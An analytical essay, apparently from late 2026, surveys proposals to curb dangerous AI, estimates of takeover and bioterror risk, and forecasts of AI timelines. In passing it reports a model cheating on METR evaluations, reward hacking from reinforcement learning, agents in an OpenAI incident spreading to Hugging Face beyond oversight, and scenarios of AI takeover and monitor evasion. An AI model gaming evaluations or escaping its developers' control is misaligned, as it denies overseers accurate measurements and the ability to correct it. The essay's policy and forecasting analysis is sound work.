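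He rejects attacks on AI companies by private individuals, partly because they would not work. Other firms would buy the chips, and other researchers would find the same ideas a few months later. A ban in one country would fail too, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. The signatories would therefore have to enforce the treaty on countries that never signed it. If North Korea, with its estimated 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data centre, he would have the signatories ask it to stop and then destroy the building with conventional weapons. He wants states to say this plainly in advance, since misread threats have started wars.

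The great powers would first have to agree. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other. But both kept their own weapons, whereas his treaty would require the countries that lead in AI to stop as well. Controlling chips may also become less effective, because strong models are easier to train in secret when they need less computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers only models above that figure.

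The ban would also do more to prevent an AI takeover than to stop private attackers. Attackers could get enough help from an AI system no better than a competent microbiologist, and a treaty that bans only superintelligence would leave such systems in use.

### Limits that AI companies agree on

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a milder plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026. They argue that even AI that shared human values could slip out of control if it were too far beyond human understanding. AI companies would therefore agree on a limit to AI's ability and exceed it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limit would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

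They would measure ability mainly by perplexity. A model reads text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 to choosing between about 2.2. Small changes in loss have gone with huge changes in ability, and Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit.

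The measure is also changing quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes six months. The public learned of the change only when OpenAI published its figures in November, which is a bad sign for deterrence between states that keep such figures secret.

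Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to IT之家, he gave the example of GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models that had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of abilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

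Kaplan also expects companies to game a limit on loss and to depend more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. He would add tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. His objection to relying on loss alone is convincing. But Altman and Brockman proposed combining loss with other tests, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests.

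Enforcement is a bigger gap. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Agreements between competitors can also break competition law, and Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026) advises companies on this risk. Amodei called for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He thinks only law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and he wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unimpressed because Anthropic still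 builds ever stronger AI to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

American companies and officials also worry that China would keep advancing its AI if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't build on American work, so an American slowdown would slow them too. This may not settle the political debate. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

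### Able states and trustworthy states

A state may be able to do what a plan requires, such as finding plotters or tracking chips, but it is trustworthy only if it also refrains from using those powers against critics, rivals or its own voters.

| Plan | What states must be able to do | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everyone | Stop nearly every plot | States, to an extreme degree |
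| Guard chips and model weights | Prevent smuggling and theft | The states and companies that keep the AI |
| Threaten rivals' AI projects | Detect a dangerous project and sabotage it | Nobody, though leaders must judge well |
| Spread defences | Pay for some of them and distribute them | Almost nobody |
| Ban superintelligence | Supervise chips everywhere and punish cheating | Whoever supervises the chips |
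| Limits agreed by companies | Very little | The companies |
| Limits set by law | Test models and block dangerous ones | The agencies that do the testing |

Deterrence suits states that distrust each other, but it doesn't protect citizens whose own government turns its AI on them. Inspections can replace some of the trust between countries that a ban requires, but they can't fully protect the world from the inspectors, who would control most of its AI computing power. Legal limits would need a regulator that blocks models only for the danger they pose. Judge Lin's finding that the American government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism shows that people can't take this for granted, though it also shows that a court can sometimes step in.

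How much trust a plan needs depends on what else a government could do with the power. If the law requires companies to check DNA orders, officials may learn who ordered which sequence, but that information is of little use against an opposition party. With the High-tech Panopticon, they would know whom every opposition politician met. Because an attack might come with only days of warning, Bostrom suggests that states could build such a system early and leave it mostly unused, but a later government could switch it on.

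Narrow checks are therefore the better place to start. They can work in biology as long as an attacker still has to buy something from a supplier who checks, though they would be useless against easy nukes, which would need only glass, metal and a battery.

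## How likely these outcomes are

How much surveillance or delay people should accept depends partly on how likely the disasters are. Researchers have estimated this in three ways: multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises, surveying people who work on AI, and having panels of forecasters study the question. The published estimates range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Nearly all concern AI destroying or disempowering humanity, and very few concern private groups with AI-designed weapons.

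### Multiplying the premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can make and carry out plans and understand how power over people could help those plans. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

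| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | First five 10 points lower | First five 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
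| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5 percent. The last two columns show how sensitive that result is to small changes in the premises. Someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each premise gets a figure more than six times that of someone slightly more optimistic. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest guesses he found reasonable, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

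In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. The second premise looks nearly settled because AI companies now compete to sell agents, and the first is much closer to settled than it was in 2021. One way to get close to his new figure is to set both premises to 100 percent and keep his other four estimates, which gives 9.9 percent.

People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer chain of premises tends to produce a lower total. When they judge later premises, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith tried to correct for these biases by reducing the argument to three premises and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the first version. His figure also leaves out disasters that don't fit the six premises, including those in which AI obeys people who misuse it.

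Multiplying single numbers also hides how unsure the estimator is. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent premises, and an estimator thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. Treating each as 50 percent gives a risk of 12.5 percent. But there is an even chance that the risk is below 1 percent, and a one-in-eight chance that it is about 73 percent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, focuses on this kind of uncertainty. It puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That is a useful way to describe uncertainty, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average, and in the example the one-in-eight case accounts for nearly three-quarters of it.

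### Surveying AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They worded the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways, and each researcher who got the question saw only one version.

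| Cause that researchers had to consider | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Researchers also thought disaster through loss of control more likely than disaster through AI in general, although the first is a special case of the second. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The words "inability to control" probably brought a particular story to mind, which made disaster seem more likely.

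Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but they are not trained forecasters, and only 15 percent of those invited to Grace and colleagues' survey took part.

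An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience, before hearing the speakers, gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who attend a talk on extinction are not typical respondents, though events in the two years between the surveys and small changes to the question may also explain part of the gap.

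The 2023 survey touched on the state's monopoly on mass violence only indirectly. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 73 percent of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. These answers don't measure how likely the scenarios are, because people may worry about something unlikely if it would be terrible.

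### Panels that argue with each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who have repeatedly made accurate predictions about events in the near future. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think the tournament was the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust its results.

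In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result could prove them wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

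In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and summarising each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

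The two groups were much closer on some other questions. Each group's median forecast gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a comfortable life under AI rule would not have counted. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would displace people as the main force that decides the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic about extinction may therefore still expect humanity to lose control of its future, but much later.

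Some of the 2022 predictions can now be checked. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. This counts against the lowest estimates of risk, since the sceptics expected the world to change slowly. But over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who predicted well in the short run did not tend toward any one view of the long run.

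The newest panel results date from May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert gives this a 2 percent chance by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 percent. The experts thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale in this second scenario.

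Combining these two figures into one requires a probability for each world. If the two worlds were equally likely and the only possibilities, the overall risk would be 6 percent. The institute had earlier published a figure of 23 percent for fast progress. This was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to say, in 2030, that the fast scenario had fitted best. A critic quoted in *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that nobody had given it as a probability, and the institute corrected its report in November 2025.

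A death toll is also a poor measure of lost control, because people could lose control without anyone dying. Another of the panel's questions is more relevant to the danger of rule by a few. Assuming fast AI progress, the median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040.

### Epidemics and the state's monopoly

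None of these surveys or panels asked how likely states are to lose their monopoly on mass violence, and direct estimates are hard to find. The closest substitutes are forecasts of human-caused epidemics.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

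*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, offers a rare comparison of such opinions with an experiment, because the team ran its survey before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Among the 77 forecasters, superforecasters expected 16 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and virologists expected 40 percent, but only 5.2 percent did. The specialists overestimated AI and the generalists did better, the reverse of what happened with the mathematics contest. AI experts may be able to judge what AI can do on a computer without anyone yet being able to judge how much it helps a person in a laboratory.

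The forecasters then reconsidered the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they gave a median of 0.7 percent. They evidently thought that laboratory skill matters but is far from the only obstacle. Estimates varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more.

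*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers and bases its estimates on historical cases and expert opinion. If AI gave another 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree the ability to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The chance over ten years would rise from about 1.5 percent to nearly 10 percent.

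Epidemic forecasts could overstate the threat to the state's monopoly on mass violence, because Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents, which don't show that private groups can kill at will. The forecasts could also be too low, since private groups could gain that ability without using it, and weapons other than germs are left out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, covers more kinds of attack. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that these experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is so much higher than the other figures that the experts can hardly have meant the death of a tenth of humanity, and the category includes hacking as well as killing.

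### Why informed people differ so much

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was worried about AI that builds smarter successors, but said "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also reports earlier estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and as high as 20 percent from Elon Musk. Amodei said 25 percent in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The sceptics in the 2023 debate stayed near 0.1 percent.

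These estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Amodei was estimating the chance of things going very badly, Hubinger of everyone dying within ten years, and Carlsmith of permanent disempowerment by 2070. A person could give 25 percent to the first, much less than 1 percent to the second and 5 percent to the third without contradiction.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who fear AI are more likely to work on its dangers, and Carlsmith noted that most of his friends and colleagues shared his concern. Selection can also lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so some of them may be dismissing an argument they haven't heard.

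Both sides in the 2023 debate considered the same question, and each could summarise the other's case well. Their remaining disagreement came from their starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is hard, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when people arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

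Even a starting estimate of the risk depends on how it is calculated. Freitas Groff (2023) collected past cases of what more capable species did to less capable ones, such as the share of large animals that died out soon after people reached a region. The estimates ranged from 0 to 67 percent. Their ordinary average was 6.69 percent, nearly thirteen times their geometric average of 0.524 percent, which gives very small values much more weight.

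New evidence should narrow the gap between the two groups, though slowly. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. One of the best tests the two groups could agree on was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the result to close only about 5 percent of the gap. OpenAI's July incident was a demonstration of roughly this kind, but the agents lost their access once people looked for them, so each side can cite it as support.

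### Whether the numbers are any use

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these figures to make policy. They think the estimates are guesses that look more scientific than they are, because there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI and no reliable theory of it. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

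A forecaster's record doesn't help either, they argue. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts on a common scoring rule to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who wrongly gives a one-in-a-million disaster a 1 percent chance could therefore keep an excellent reputation for life. The number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. With a floor of 10 percent, it would still take about ten thousand, far more than anyone has made about AI.

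Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check these probabilities, and the spread of estimates supports their point. They go too far when they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and even that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay asked why the same uncertainty doesn't also weaken the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That principle is reasonable for censorship or surveillance, but it is less convincing when one company's freedom to release a model puts other people's lives at risk.

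Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, makes a more modest case for such numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that policymakers already assume the risks are large or small when they choose what to do, and that stating the assumption lets others disagree with it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate thought a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, so for that person the disagreement between the two groups made no practical difference.

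More expensive or restrictive measures need more reliable estimates to justify them. The bioterrorism study estimates that its scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss it values at about $100 billion. Even if that is ten times too high, the loss is $10 billion a year, and checking DNA orders would probably cost much less. A worldwide ban on superintelligence or a system that watches everyone would be so expensive or restrict freedom so much that a tenfold error could decide whether it was worthwhile, so proposals for either need better evidence than a survey median.

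## How soon these outcomes could come

How soon a disaster could come affects which measures are worth starting now, because some take much longer to prepare than others. A government could require checks on DNA orders within a year or two, but the inspections and trust behind arms-control treaties took decades to build, as Anthropic points out.

Forecasters often disagree about AI because they are predicting the timing of different events. The four that matter here are AI gaining a dangerous ability, people widely adopting it, harm occurring, and the harm becoming irreversible.

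These dates can come in an unexpected order. If an open-weight model could help someone start an epidemic, that help can't be withdrawn once the model is released, which may be years before anyone dies. A country's voters could also lose the ability to recover control while their incomes are still rising. In OpenAI's July incident, harm came before adoption, since most of the agents ran on an experimental model that no customer had used.

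| Outcome | Ability it needs | Who has to adopt AI | What would make it hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group kills thousands | A tutor as good as a competent specialist | Only the attackers | Anyone can download the tutor |
| AI-enabled coup | Machines that reliably obey, or very strong hacking | The armed forces, in most versions | The ruler no longer needs people who might refuse |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that does most work more cheaply than people | Most of the economy and government | Governments no longer depend on their citizens |
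| AI takeover | Hacking, planning and research near the superhuman level | At first, perhaps only the AI's developer | People can no longer find or stop the systems |

Most published forecasts are about superhuman or nearly superhuman AI, but the first two outcomes in the table might not require it. An untrained attacker might need only a patient AI tutor of ordinary ability, and for a head of state plotting a coup, an AI's obedience matters more than its intelligence. So someone who doesn't expect superhuman AI until 2040 can't assume that both outcomes are at least that far away.

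### The length of task that AI can finish

The best-known evidence for short timelines is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and hacking, and uses their average time as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

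chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its "time horizon"), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about four hours, which is what the formula gives if h is 16 hours and b is 1.

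In January METR put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole record. If a twelve-hour horizon in early 2026 keeps doubling every four months, it would reach a working month (160 hours) around the middle of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would reach them in spring 2028 and the middle of 2030.

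The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the projected dates by only about five months.

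A more serious problem is that equal multiples may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and early 2025 came from crossing this easier range, but the models' horizons have kept growing since they passed it.

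METR is also running out of long tasks. It regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

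In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

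### AI that speeds up AI research

The length of the tasks AI can complete matters most if those tasks include improving AI. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, the models did not choose the goal or how it was scored, and Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

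According to OpenAI's November figures, its agents' success rate on real work tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, Infobae reports. Agents still often hand in work that looks finished but contains serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

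The finding that changed most minds came from four researchers at METR, an outside group, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw nothing that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this.

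Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Some of the speed-up may also have come from Anthropic catching up with rivals or spending more. Still, the investigators saw the removed evidence and were free to state their main conclusions as they wished. The report is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though it is weak evidence of exactly how much.

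### Forecasts from autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, responded within a week with its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defines this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. The group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

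The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods start from the same report on one company, so a mistake in METR's estimate would move their dates together. Even on its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the group believed METR had found. The group took this as a reason to distrust the model, but it is also a reason to ask for more data.

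Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work "totally wrong", because today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

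Two founders of Google DeepMind expect similar dates. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" better than even odds of arriving before 2028, according to a November report on Digg. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies benefit when people believe their products will soon be extraordinary, though Kokotajlo's group and Patel reached similar dates while warning about such systems.

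Besides these forecasts of ability, a few people have warned that harm could come within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

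Most people who fear an AI takeover expect such dangers to be years away, according to Mother Jones. Mowshowitz, who takes these dangers seriously, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that a point of no return that year is realistic but unlikely. It makes sense that the point of no return is less likely, because an AI system that excels at research would still have to turn its discoveries into power over people. Cotra's forecast of a hidden rogue deployment by February concerns only an early step toward a takeover.

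### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that adoption lags far behind invention, especially where mistakes can kill people. They cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Reorganising work is also slow, and factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform risky fields over decades, giving people time to fix what goes wrong. METR's November update did not change Kapoor's mind, and he said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

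The argument is strongest against gradual disempowerment, which needs AI throughout the economy and government. It also makes the "country of geniuses" seem less urgent for most ministries and hospitals. But it hardly applies to the companies that build AI. They don't wait for a regulator's approval before using their own models, and OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. An AI system could escape correction inside its developer's own computers without having any customers. The July agents were still in a test when they reached Hugging Face.

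Armed forces can also adopt technology quickly when they fear losing, as Ukraine has with ground robots. Private attackers adopt it even faster because nobody certifies their tools. Slow adoption therefore offers the least protection against private attackers and against an AI takeover that starts inside a company, the cases where warning would be shortest.

### Messy work and the physical world

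In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the trend measurements by comparing them with data OpenAI and Google have published on agents doing real tasks inside the two companies. Agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for vague or impossible assignments. Extrapolations from METR's tests overstated these lengths by factors of 41 and 33.

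A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work improved as fast as test scores, it would lag by only twenty months. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay much longer. His evidence is better than a benchmark for judging when AI could replace a research staff. It is less reassuring about danger, because some harmful tasks can succeed after repeated failures. A hacker whose agent fails nine times in ten can run it again. Low reliability is a real obstacle for an AI system trying to stay hidden from its makers, because one clumsy attempt may expose it.

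In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson suggests that people who are good at mathematics learn other things easily because they have better brains, and that an AI system trained on mathematics need not share this advantage. It might have to learn thousands of occupations more or less one by one. Recent events fit his view fairly well. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. A computer could check that proof, but physics ultimately has to wait for experiments, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* observes. Similarly, in the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, models that did superbly on paper helped little at the bench.

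Physical production also takes time to expand. Suppose factories made 100,000 humanoid robots next year and doubled their output annually. They would need ten years to reach 100 million a year, still few beside a world workforce of more than three billion. Anthropic lists energy, chip factories and electricity grids among the things that could hold AI back, and adds that even a highly intelligent AI would have to wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Patel published in November. He nevertheless put about a 20 percent chance on an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is a high probability for something that few governments have prepared for.

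Physical limits would delay an economy that runs without people far more than they would delay a disaster, because AI can do hacking, fraud and weapons design through a computer and can pay or deceive people to do the rest. Hanson grants that a single AI far ahead of others in military and security software could upset the balance of power, though he worries much less if many firms offer similar ability.

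### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of advanced AI have been too early before. In the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 estimated an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The estimate in a similar survey a year earlier was 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2116, which suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers more than any theory of progress did.

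*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives a detailed scenario with numbers. In that scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
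| Score on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
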